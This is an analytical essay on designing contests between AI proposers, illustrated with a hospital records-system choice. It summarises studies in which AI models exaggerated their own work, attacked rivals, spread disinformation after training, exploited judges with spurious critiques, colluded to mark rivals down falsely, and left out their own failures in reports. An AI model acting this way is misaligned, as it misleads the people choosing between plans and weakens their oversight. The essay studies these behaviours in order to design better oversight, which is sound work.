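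The evidence on human judges is less direct. Hamrak, Simonovits and Szucs (2024) ran a large survey experiment on how voters respond to accused politicians, reported in *Equilibrium communication in political scandals*. The results supported their model's prediction that a denial can win support even when evidence of guilt might still come out. Human managers, too, might drop a true objection because the accused proposer denied it.

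### Believing too much and dismissing true warnings

A judge can go wrong by acting on accusations that carry no information, or by ignoring accusations that do. To compare the two errors, suppose that flaws are rarer than before but much more harmful. Management has only one plan left to consider, with a 10% chance of a flaw that would cost the hospital 50, so without any criticism the plan is still worth +4. A rival that hopes to win a later contract accuses the plan whenever it has a flaw, and sometimes when it doesn't. The table compares rejecting every accused plan with ignoring all accusations.

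| Share of sound plans that the rival falsely accuses | Average result if management rejects accused plans | Average result if it ignores accusations |
|---|---|---|
| None | +9 | +4 |
| 1/10 | +8.1 | +4 |
| 1/2 | +4.5 | +4 |
| All | 0 | +4 |

Management should reject accused plans as long as the rival falsely accuses fewer than 5/9 of sound plans. The threshold is this high because a flaw would do so much damage. But if the rival accuses every plan, this policy lets it veto them all, and the hospital never replaces its old system.

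No single level of trust suits every rival, so management needs to estimate how often its proposers accuse falsely. It could mix plans it knows to be sound into the contests, perhaps ones that other hospitals have already carried out successfully, and count the accusations against them. Trials with planted flaws measure only how often a proposer reports real flaws, so a proposer that accused every plan would get a perfect score. The sound plans have to be hard to recognise, or a proposer could avoid accusing them and still make false accusations against its real rivals.

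## Do competing AI proposers attack the plan or the rival?

Plan A's proposer can attack plan B with a specific claim that the technicians can test, for instance that plan B splits some patients' prescriptions. It can also make vaguer remarks, for instance that plan B shows no grasp of how a hospital works or that its author is careless. No test would settle these remarks, and plan A's proposer could make them without reading plan B.

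A specific claim against plan B wins the contest for the accuser if the technicians confirm it. If they find it false, management will trust the accuser less and may think better of plan B. A vague attack is safer because nobody can refute it, but it does less damage.

### When a vague attack pays better

Suppose the proposers compete for the simple prize and B's proposer stays silent. If A's proposer makes a claim that can be checked, management adopts plan A if the claim is confirmed and plan B if it isn't. Management also gives vague attacks a little weight, so a vague attack by A's proposer raises plan A's chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.6.

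| What A's proposer knows | Silence | Specific claim | Vague attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real flaw that the technicians are sure to confirm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A real flaw that they have a 40% chance of confirming | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| No flaw, so it would have to invent one | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

A's proposer makes the specific claim only if it expects the technicians to confirm it more than 60% of the time. The middle row is the worrying one because A's proposer is right about a flaw in plan B but does better by calling the plan reckless, which doesn't tell management where to look. The flaw might be a rare interaction between two pieces of software that takes forty pages to explain.

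Punishing failed claims harshly is part of the problem. If a failed check left the two plans tied, the specific claim in the middle row would be worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and A's proposer would make it. Management should therefore penalize only claims that the technicians prove false, not those they can't settle.

Giving weight to vague attacks also discourages proposers from looking for real flaws. Suppose inspecting plan B takes effort worth a tenth of the prize to A's proposer and has a 24% chance of turning up a flaw that the technicians will confirm. If vague attacks have no effect, inspection raises A's chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.62, which justifies the effort. If a vague attack alone raises A's chance to 0.6, inspection raises it only to 0.696. That gain is less than a tenth, so A's proposer does better to attack plan B without inspecting it.

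A judge that knew this would treat a vague attack much like silence, because a proposer that had found a checkable flaw in the rival's plan would have named it. Real judges may be less careful, since AI judges, as described earlier, often give in to baseless criticism.

Attacks can also annoy the audience. *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025) reviews research suggesting that political parties weigh the expected gains from an attack against the risk of backlash. Where several parties compete, an attack may hurt its target but benefit a party that stayed out. Having many proposers might therefore discourage vague attacks, just as it discourages useful reports.

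### Models told that losers will be removed

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to a contest between AI proposers. Four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) took part in group discussions. In each round, all four read everything from the earlier rounds and then wrote proposals simultaneously. In the competitive version, their instructions described a zero-sum game with one winner. A model could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, and a losing model would receive nothing and be "removed from the platform". The researchers compared this with an ordinary discussion without that pressure.

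The three tasks were to answer hard factual questions that required a lot of searching, write a research proposal, and write a short essay arguing for a position on a social issue. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 4 for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggeration of the model's own work, and aggressiveness towards the others. The over-competition score is the average of these four scores.

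| Task and measure | Ordinary discussion | Contest | Contest with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Fact-finding: aggressiveness alone | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Research proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research proposals: aggressiveness alone | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| Persuasion: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasion: aggressiveness alone | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.62 |

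The models' output contained even more boasting than attacks. On the research task, the score for exaggeration rose from 0.74 to 2.62. The essays also became less accurate. When another AI system checked their factual claims against search results, the average factuality score fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On the research task it fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and accuracy in fact-finding fell from 24% to 20%.

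Aggressiveness rose least on the questions with a single right answer. This fits the calculation above if the models expected an evaluator to check factual answers, but short factual answers also leave less room for rhetoric. About four in five of these answers were wrong, so the models had many real errors to point out, but Ma and colleagues do not report how often the models did so.

The fair judge was another AI system, which scored the proposals after each round on criteria suited to the task and gave all the competitors feedback on the proposals' flaws. Adding this judge nearly ended the attacks in the research discussions, but exaggeration there fell only from 2.62 to 1.76. Factuality partly recovered in the essays, to 0.36. In fact-finding, accuracy halved to 10%, perhaps because the judge's comments made the models settle on an answer too early.

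In another version, the models voted each round on which proposal was worst, and the one with the most votes was eliminated. This also made the proposals politer, with aggressiveness on the research task falling to 0.31. But the models' explanations of their votes scored 1.44 in the first round and 1.84 by the third, so the models may have moved their attacks from the proposals to the explanations. They also became more willing to vote against a rival just to protect themselves. Even so, the results roughly matched the models' ranking on a public leaderboard, so the votes seem to have partly reflected quality.

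The experiment has serious limits as a guide to the hospital's problem. Few designers would threaten a proposer with removal, and the experiment combined that threat with the zero-sum rule, so we can't tell which changed the models' behaviour. The models were also following instructions, nobody had trained them to win, and AI graders scored everything.

Most importantly, the measure of aggressiveness doesn't separate good criticism from bad. It covers insults, but also belittling a rival's ideas as incomplete or inferior, a criticism that may well be correct. In one sample from the study, a model dismisses the other plans for curbing surveillance as "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric". In the same passage, the model also objects that a rival's tax scheme would fail if companies moved to privacy havens. A judge could check that objection and would want to hear it, even if the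 rest of the passage was rude. The study shows that pressure to win made these models more hostile, but not whether it made them expose more or fewer real flaws.

### Models trained to win

Competition can also affect behaviour through training, even when the instructions contain no threat. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then reinforced the message that the majority preferred. A second method also taught the model to predict what these people would think of each message.

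The trained models won a little more often and were mostly less honest, despite instructions to be truthful. In the election task, simulated voters preferred the trained models' statements 52% to 55% of the time, while the share of statements containing disinformation rose from 5–6% to 6–7%. The study's most striking figure, a 189% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts, while the other model's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Only the sales task was tested on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

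In one example, a model learned to make a vague attack. Before training, it described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it described the candidate as standing against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which is hard to refute because it doesn't specify who did what. However, the two competing messages were always about the same candidate, and El and Zou did not ask the models to criticise a rival's message. Their results suggest that an audience can teach a model to attack, but they provide little evidence about whether the model would have found real flaws in a competing plan.

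Penalties for dishonesty may matter more than instructions to be honest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studied AI sellers competing for customers in an online marketplace. The sellers freely invented product features when lying had no penalty, and did so much less once it reduced their sales. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model overstated its confidence by 0.218 on average when its reward depended only on being selected, although its answer and evidence stayed the same. When the reward also depended on the accuracy of its stated confidence, the overstatement fell to 0.070. Both experiments concern what a system says about its own work, so they are weaker evidence about attacks on rivals. But a proposer that faces no penalty for a false attack is in a similar position to the sellers who could lie without penalty.

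In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model solve a mathematics problem and trained another to criticise the solution. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic's interests were directly opposed to the solver's, because its reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. It therefore gained from getting correct solutions rejected as well as incorrect ones.

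In early trials, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this. The solver then reached a peak accuracy of about 75%, compared with 73% when it trained without a critic, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The researchers think a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it, though they note that a word limit also prevents it from explaining some points properly. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

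Critics with no reward for winning may err in the opposite direction. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let a critic agree or disagree with proposed solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. When the critics were wrong, they had usually endorsed a bad solution rather than invented an objection to a good one. In three of the five model pairings, hearing from the critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right ones about as often as before. The tasks and models differ from those of Kenton and colleagues, so this isn't a clean test of the reward's effect, but these models don't seem to invent objections by default.

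### When the critic knows the honest score

Researchers can measure false criticism directly only if they know what an honest critic would have said. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a scientific conference in which the honest score is known. Fifty AI agents wrote papers and reviewed one another's over ten rounds, knowing that the papers they reviewed were competing with their own. The simulation gave each reviewer the honest score, and the reviewer could either report it or mark a rival's paper down by two levels. A false score had a 1% chance of being caught in an audit, and the penalty was a two-round suspension.

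The table shows how often agents marked a rival down when they had the chance. Some agents belonged to an alliance of five, and in the first two rows of results its members also had the goal of getting each other's papers accepted.

| Conference rules and goal | Model | Agents outside an alliance | Alliance members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on submissions, shared goal | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 75% |
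| Fixed limit on submissions, shared goal | Qwen3.7-Flash | 13% | 30% |
| Fixed limit on submissions, own papers only | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 39% |
| Fixed limit on submissions, own papers only | Qwen3.7-Flash | 15% | 26% |

Agents acting alone were honest most of the time, but they had little to gain from dishonesty, because marking down one paper among many does little for the reviewer's own papers. Two proposers competing for one contract have far more to gain, so they could be dishonest much more often. The agents also reported only a number, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have backed a false score with specific false claims or vague ones.

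The alliances are also a worry. Members with a shared goal have a good reason to mark outsiders down, because any member may get the place that opens up. But members marked outsiders down more often than other agents did even when instructed to count only their own papers. If the hospital took several proposals from one developer's models and told them so, those models might treat the other proposers as outsiders without any reward for it. Management could avoid this by not telling proposers who their competitors are.

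### People who rate their own competitors

Experiments with people show more clearly how the choice of attack depends on what others can check. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010), 160 students worked in groups of eight for half an hour, printing letters and putting them into hand-addressed envelopes. Each student then counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A postal worker with no stake in the result did the same.

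Some groups of students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In others, the best worker also received $25. In the most competitive groups, students' ratings of each other helped decide both their pay and who won the bonus, so each student's best strategy was to report that every rival had produced nothing.

In the groups with a bonus, only 9 of about 280 counts were zero. But fewer than half of the counts were correct, compared with almost 80% in the groups without a bonus. Students mostly undercounted people who had produced more than they had, and a rival who was four envelopes ahead could expect a report of three.

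Students were much more willing to underrate the quality of a rival's work than to undercount the rival's envelopes, since a low rating could pass for an honest opinion. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a student would rate an equally productive rival's quality about 0.19 lower than the postal worker did, but would undercount that rival's envelopes by only about a tenth of an envelope. Some of the underrating wasn't strategic, because students also gave rivals low quality ratings in groups with a bonus where those ratings had no effect on pay.

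The unfair ratings also reduced how much students worked. Students in the groups where rivals' ratings counted towards the bonus produced about 2.5 fewer envelopes each than students competing for the same bonus without such ratings, and only 60% of them expected others to report their output correctly. An AI proposer might likewise learn to put less into a plan if its quality did little to protect it from attack. The comparison is loose, because people resent unfair treatment and get tired, but training would teach a proposer something similar if good plans kept losing to vague criticism.

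*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) reports a second experiment, on work that has no obvious measure of quality. The 144 participants (a figure from The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*) produced creative work and reviewed each other's for exhibitions. Competition made the work more varied and innovative, but it made the reviews less fair and reduced agreement between reviewers. Times Higher Education reported that participants marked rivals down to improve their own chances and rejected more work, yet the accepted art was no better. A plan is easier to test than a picture, but management would face much the same problem when proposers criticise a rival plan's tone, ambition or general approach.

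*Sabotage in Tournaments* describes laboratory contests in which people worked harder and sabotaged each other more when the gap between the winner's and loser's pay was larger. They sabotaged each other less when the instructions used the word "sabotage". Hospital management could try both remedies on AI proposers by giving the loser part of the prize and by stating in the instructions that unsupported attacks are misconduct. Sharing the prize would probably also weaken the incentive to write a good plan, and nobody knows whether naming the misconduct would work on AI systems as it does on people.

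A simpler measure is to restrict what proposers can include in an accusation. Management could require them to name a step in the plan, state what will go wrong and propose a way to check. It would withhold everything else from the judge, especially remarks about the rival. A's proposer could still warn that plan B splits prescriptions, but it couldn't call plan B reckless. The drawback is that a proposer that finds a real flaw might stay silent if the flaw is hard to confirm. In the earlier example, it would have a 0.4 chance of winning if it spoke and 0.5 if it didn't. Management could restore the incentive to speak by treating the two plans as equal when the technicians can't settle a claim.

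## Will a proposer admit its own weaknesses before a rival exposes them?

A plan's author often knows its flaws better than any rival. Suppose A's proposer realises that its conversion software drops old allergy notes. It can stay silent and hope that B's proposer misses the problem, or it can admit the flaw and offer a way to manage it, such as keeping the old notes on a read-only screen until pharmacists have copied them across. The remedy costs money, so A's proposer may lose the contract by admitting the flaw.

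Let *a* be plan A's chance of winning if its proposer admits a flaw, *e* its chance if B's proposer exposes the flaw, and *s* its chance if the flaw stays hidden. If A's proposer stays silent and the chance of exposure is *q*, plan A's chance of winning is *qe* + (1 − *q*)*s*. A's proposer should admit the flaw when *a* is greater than this. With *a* = 0.3, *e* = 0 and *s* = 0.5, the chance of winning after staying silent is 0.5(1 − *q*), so A's proposer should admit the flaw when *q* exceeds 0.4.

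More generally, as long as *s* is greater than *e*, the proposer does better by admitting a weakness when *q* exceeds (*s* − *a*)/(*s* − *e*). The table shows how this threshold changes, with a penalty for concealment counted as a lower *e*.

| Situation | *a* | *e* | *s* | Admission pays if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| The author has a cheap, convincing remedy | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
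| The author has no good remedy | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| An exposed plan can still win | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Exposure also brings a penalty of a fifth of the prize | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Management treats admitted and exposed flaws alike | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Never |

If management treats a flaw the same way whoever reports it, an author loses nothing by waiting to see whether anyone notices. To get admissions, management has to make exposure worse for the author than admission. It could penalise concealment or accept repairs only for flaws that the author admits, though the second rule would sometimes mean rejecting a repairable plan.

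Management can raise *q* by giving rivals full access to each other's plans, collecting sealed reports and running its own checks. But rivals won't raise *q* for a flaw they share, such as the faulty export, and admitting such a flaw reduces *a* to 0.

### A threat that the rival never carries out

If A's proposer admits its flaw, B's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7 without B's proposer having to report anything. B's proposer only needs A's proposer to believe that *q* is above 0.4.

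Suppose B's proposer has found the flaw, but proving it would take effort worth 0.4 of the prize. Reporting the flaw is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to B's proposer and silence is worth 0.5, so its threat to report is credible. It would gain most, 0.7, if the threat led A's proposer to admit the flaw. If the proof took effort worth only 0.1, reporting would be worth 0.9, and B's proposer would do better to keep its discovery secret until A's proposer could no longer confess.

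A rival that has found no flaws still gains if the proposer admits one, so it has a reason to bluff. Management therefore shouldn't rely on proposers to warn each other. It could set a deadline for admissions, announce that a thorough inspection will follow, and forbid proposers to hint at what they have found before then.

### Why some bad news stays hidden

The value of silence depends on what management expects. If it expects every proposer with a flawed plan to admit the flaw, it will take silence as a sign that a plan is sound. If this raises *s* from 0.5 to 1, admitting a flaw is the better choice only when *q* exceeds 0.7. With *q* = 0.5, A's proposer would admit the flaw if management expected silence, but stay silent if management expected an admission, so the only stable outcome is for it to admit the flaw some of the time.

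Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find the same pattern in a model of company managers. One of their examples is the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. In the model, a manager learns privately when the firm's assets lose their value. The share price is the market's estimate of the chance that the assets still have their value, and the manager wants it to stay high. Admitting a permanent loss sends the price to 0. Outside news reveals a hidden loss at a rate of *μ* a year and brings a penalty that averages *θ*. The manager therefore does better by hiding the loss as long as the price is above *μθ*, the expected penalty per year.

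Suppose losses occur at a rate of 0.3 a year, outside news exposes hidden ones at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the penalty is 1.2. The manager hides any loss for about the first 2.9 years, while the price drifts down from 1 to 0.6 because investors grow suspicious. After that, a manager with a loss to hide admits it at a random time, at a rate of 0.25 a year. A third of the losses still hidden at that point come out through admission and two thirds through exposure. The price stays at 0.6 until an admission or exposure, because the chance of an admission makes continued silence mildly good news.

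This equilibrium exists only if good news is expensive to prove, as it is for a hospital plan. If the expected penalty reached 1 a year, the most the manager could gain from a high price, the manager would disclose all bad news.

Heavy penalties are less effective when exposure depends on someone who investigates for a reward. In Marinovic and Varas's version with a paid whistle-blower, some concealment must remain, because otherwise the whistle-blower would have no reason to investigate. If finding a hidden loss costs the whistle-blower a fifth of the reward, the chance of a hidden loss settles at 20%. Doubling the penalty without raising the reward leaves that chance unchanged, because the whistle-blower then investigates half as much. Similarly, a rival proposer won't spend effort inspecting plans if their proposers always admit the flaws. This gives management another reason to require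 or pay for inspections.

Managers in the model also delay disclosing bad news when the assets might recover. If the assets have a fixed life, bad news tends to come out just before that life ends. An AI proposer that hopes to fix a flaw might likewise wait until the last day to admit it, so management should set its deadline for admissions early enough to act on them.

Penalties may also affect which flaws a proposer discloses. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023) find in their model that a lower risk of lawsuits makes firms disclose less of their very bad news but more of their mildly bad news. If the same holds for plans, heavier penalties would make proposers disclose more of their serious flaws and fewer of their small ones. The hospital would probably accept that tradeoff.

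### What mock trials show about confessing first

Psychologists call it *stealing thunder* when people reveal damaging information about themselves, or lawyers about their clients, before an opponent can. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) reported the first experiments. In one, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial, in which the damaging evidence was missing, came from the prosecutor, or came first from the defence lawyer and then from the prosecutor. In the other, 148 students heard a negligence trial in which either the witness himself or the opposing lawyer revealed the damaging evidence. In both trials, revealing the evidence first significantly reduced the damage, apparently by making the person who revealed it more credible.

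In the master's thesis *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, Kotowski (2004) describes a common pattern in the early research. People were most persuasive when the damaging information never came out, less so when they revealed it themselves, and least when somebody else did. In the admission rule, this means that *s* > *a* > *e*. Kotowski then compared courtroom, interpersonal and relational settings in a new experiment, but the results did not support the hypotheses.

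More recent work suggests the average benefit is small. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) pooled six of their own experiments with 1,573 students, including ones that had not worked individually. Participants read about a politician who had accepted prohibited donations or a doctor who had neglected a patient. They rated him higher when he confessed than when a third party exposed him, with correlations of 0.13 for trustworthiness, 0.09 for credibility and 0.08 for expertise. Explaining why he had confessed, or how he had discovered the problem, raised trustworthiness further by about the same amount.

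A correlation of 0.13 corresponds roughly to a gap of 13 percentage points between two groups that would otherwise split evenly. If *a* were 0.3 and *e* only 0.13 lower, a proposer would confess only if *q* were above 0.61. The conversion from ratings to choices is loose, but it suggests that goodwill towards honest authors won't produce many admissions unless management adds rules that reward admissions.

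A proposer can also lose the goodwill it gains by confessing. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the tactic stopped working once the opposing lawyer pointed it out to mock jurors. B's proposer could tell management that A's proposer confessed only to look honest. *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts* reports that confessing first reduced guilty verdicts only when jurors could not think carefully about the case. Someone who judges the plans carefully may therefore give a proposer little credit for confessing, and the proposer would have to rely on its remedy for the weakness.

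A strong threat of exposure may reduce the credit a proposer gets for confessing. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite work by Krylova and others in which people gave more credit for a confession when discovery had been unlikely. If raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.6 made management cynical enough to lower *a* from 0.3 to 0.15, A's proposer would still stay silent, because silence would be worth 0.2.

What a proposer says when admitting a flaw also matters. Across four experiments, *Stealing thunder* (2021) found that detailed confessions protected people's reputations, while vague or moderately specific ones gave limited protection. A meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, messages that raised and answered an objection were more persuasive than messages that ignored it, while messages that raised it without answering it were less persuasive.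 This supports admitting a flaw together with a remedy, although the advantage isn't dependable. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices and found typical correlations of about 0.10, and the choice that usually worked better sometimes did worse.

### Confessions that mislead the judge

A proposer can earn credit for candour by admitting something trivial. Plan A's proposer might admit that nurses will need an extra day of training but leave out the allergy notes. Suppose this raises management's trust in plan A slightly, increasing *s* to 0.55, and draws attention away from the records, reducing *q* from 0.5 to 0.3. Plan A then has a 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 chance of winning, compared with 0.3 for a full admission and 0.25 for silence. To make the full admission more attractive, management would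 have to penalise a proposer by at least 0.29 of the prize if somebody exposed a serious flaw it had left out.

AI judges may be easier than human judges to distract with minor admissions. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI and human reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The AI reviews were 4.5 times as consistent as the human reviews with the limitations that authors had disclosed. Ye and colleagues warn that authors could exploit this by highlighting insignificant limitations. A reviewer who repeats an author's list hasn't necessarily missed something worse, and today's models are much stronger than those in the study. But management could avoid the risk by having its AI judge inspect each plan before reading the proposer's admissions.

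A proposer could also bury a serious flaw in a long list. If it admits to 60 possible problems and the technicians have time to check 12 at random, they have a one in five chance of checking the one that matters, and the proposer can still claim it disclosed the flaw. Management could limit each proposer to five admissions, ranked by expected harm, and treat any serious flaw left out as concealed. Or it could let B's proposer, who gains by picking the worst items on A's list, choose which ones the technicians check first.

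Judges can discourage proposers from admitting flaws by penalizing them for it. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI reviewers, lists bias against honest disclosure of limitations as a documented risk. If management simply counted admitted flaws, a proposer that admitted three would lose to one that hid ten. In the original example, cutting *a* from 0.3 to 0.05 would raise the threshold for *q* from 0.4 to 0.9. Management could test its AI judge for this bias by showing it the same flawed plan with and without the admission and checking that it doesn't prefer the version that hides the flaw.

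### Do AI systems admit their own faults?

AI systems often fail to mention their faults even when they haven't been trained to compete. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested coding agents that had to keep building on their own code, and labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports. Two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of the steps they failed, while no other model reported them in more than 37%. Many agents had seen evidence of a defect during their work but had explained it away or stopped anyway. A higher *q* would do little to make an agent disclose a flaw if it has convinced itself that its work is fine.

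Deliberate-looking deception seems less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 configurations of coding agents small jobs with a tempting shortcut that looked like a finished solution. In 12 attempts, most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst two did so twice. The jobs were short and had no competitor or prize, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if confessing would lose it a contract.

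Developers can also train models to confess without the threat of exposure by a rival. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. They rewarded the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model had done the task, and the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour.

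The separation removes proposers' main reason to stay silent under the admission rule, because a confession no longer lowers the plan's reward. It would be hard to maintain in the hospital's contest, because management wants to use the confession to choose a plan. One option is to train proposers with two judges, one that sets the plan's reward without seeing the confession and another that rewards the confession for honesty. Management would then read both the plans and the confessions when making a real choice. But the proposers might behave differently if they could tell that a confession now affected whether they won.

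A related method trains models to admit simple mistakes and relies on the habit carrying over to other admissions. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used 770 examples in which a model admitted its own factual errors. When questioned, the trained models then revealed hidden goals nearly every time, while models without this training almost never did. The trained models revealed the goals even when their instructions told them to keep the goal secret and gave them a false one as a decoy, which is encouraging for a judge worried that proposers will admit only trivial weaknesses. But the hidden goals came from the models' instructions, and a goal that a model had picked up in training might be harder to bring out. The models also confessed when questioned, so management should question proposers directly as well as invite admissions.

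*Split Personality Training* takes the separation further by training an honest persona in an add-on that stays switched off while the model does its main task. Training the persona therefore cannot change how the model does that task. The two earlier methods adjust the same model that does the task, which could in theory make it less capable. This method does not involve a rival either.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the threat of exposure by a rival makes AI systems more candid. An experimenter could give proposers plans with known flaws, tell them that a rival will expose a flaw with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1, and count the admissions. The admission rule predicts that admissions will rise with this probability, unless the proposers don't recognise the flaws or training has made them confess regardless of the threat.

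A rival would probably be a useful addition to trained confessions. If the hospital pays for each admission and nobody else would find the flaw, the payment has to exceed 0.2 of the prize to make confessing better than silence. The proposer of a flawed plan would then expect more than the 0.5 that a sound plan would earn, so it would have a reason to add flaws and confess to them. If a rival would expose the flaw 20% of the time, the proposer can expect only 0.4 from staying silent. A payment between 0.1 and 0.2 then makes confessing better than silence, while a flawed plan still earns less than a sound one.

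Rewarding honesty, as OpenAI did, avoids this problem because a truthful report of no flaws gets the same reward as a truthful confession. But the grader has to recognise when a report of no flaws is false, and a rival can provide the evidence by finding a flaw the proposer didn't admit.

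## How does criticising a plan differ from debating a question with a fixed answer?

Much of the evidence that AI systems can keep each other honest comes from research on debate, nearly all of which concerns questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. The hospital's choice between a weekend switch and a year-long one has no known answer, so these results help management only if debate doesn't depend on features that plans lack.

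Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the debate method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner, for instance by asking who said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, and training reinforces whatever wins. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

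Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, a debater facing an equally able opponent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis that experiments must test for each kind of question.

### Alaska or Bali

"AI Safety via Debate" uses a choice between two plans as its main example. Someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then reveals a hidden flaw: "Bali is out since your passport won't arrive in time." Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side gives up because it doubts that another statement would change the judge's mind.

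The judge could have felt sure too early. After Bob's first statement, Bali looked like the obvious choice because the judge had forgotten about the passport. After Alice's reply, Alaska looked right because the judge didn't know about the faster service.

The debaters never list everything relevant to the holiday, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer weather. If they had ten options at each of four turns, there would be 10,000 possible debates, and the judge reads one. That can be enough because each debater picks its best reply. If Alice had a more damaging objection to Bali, she would have used it. One exchange between skilled debaters is therefore evidence about all the exchanges they didn't choose. Similarly, a beginner who doesn't understand the moves can get a good idea of which of two Go professionals is stronger by seeing who wins a game.

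In debates about some questions with a fixed answer, an opponent can always expose a wrong answer. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but can ask her for the number in each half of the range and check that the two add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. The judge then asks her to split that half in the same way. After about twenty halvings, Alice and Bob disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Bob could challenge the total cost of a hospital plan in much the same way, by pointing to the half of the budget that contains the error.

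The debaters have to stick to their answers, though. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. Irving and colleagues tested the effect of this rule with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge, which saw nothing else. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could settle on any wrong digit during the debate.

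### What changes when the debaters argue about plans

The holiday example works smoothly partly because the plans are one word long and the judge can easily compare them. More realistic plans differ from fixed answers in several respects:

| | Question with a fixed answer | Choice between two plans |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of refuting one side | Proves the other side right if there are only two possible answers | Leaves open whether the other plan is any good |
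| Response to criticism | The answer stays the same | The author can revise the plan |
| What makes a verdict right | Facts that already hold | Future events and the judge's values |
| Training and scoring | Researchers can use an answer key | No answer key exists |
| Typical argument | Often turns on one fact or step | Weighs many advantages and drawbacks together |

When a question has only two possible answers, such as whether the old records system can export scanned documents, refuting one answer establishes the other. Two competing plans, however, can both be sound or both be flawed, and with the hospital's original numbers this happens in 58% of contests. Exposing a flaw in plan B still leaves a 30% chance that plan A is flawed too.

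When both plans are sound, choosing the worse one does little harm, but each debater still needs something to say against the other's plan. If they exaggerate small drawbacks convincingly, management may reject both plans and lose a benefit of 10.

When both plans are flawed, the difficulty comes more from making each debater defend its own plan than from debating plans. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their answers, so a debater could answer "keep the old system". Suppose both plans rely on the faulty export and B's proposer defends plan B. If A's proposer abandons plan A before the argument starts, argues for the old system and reports the export problem, it wins once the technicians confirm the problem. A zero-sum reward for winning the debate, rather than for getting a plan adopted, would therefore give proposers a reason to expose even a shared flaw. If both proposers switched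 to the old system, they would tie and the hospital would rightly reject both plans. Proposers would still have some reason to write good plans, because arguing for the old system should lose to a sound plan.

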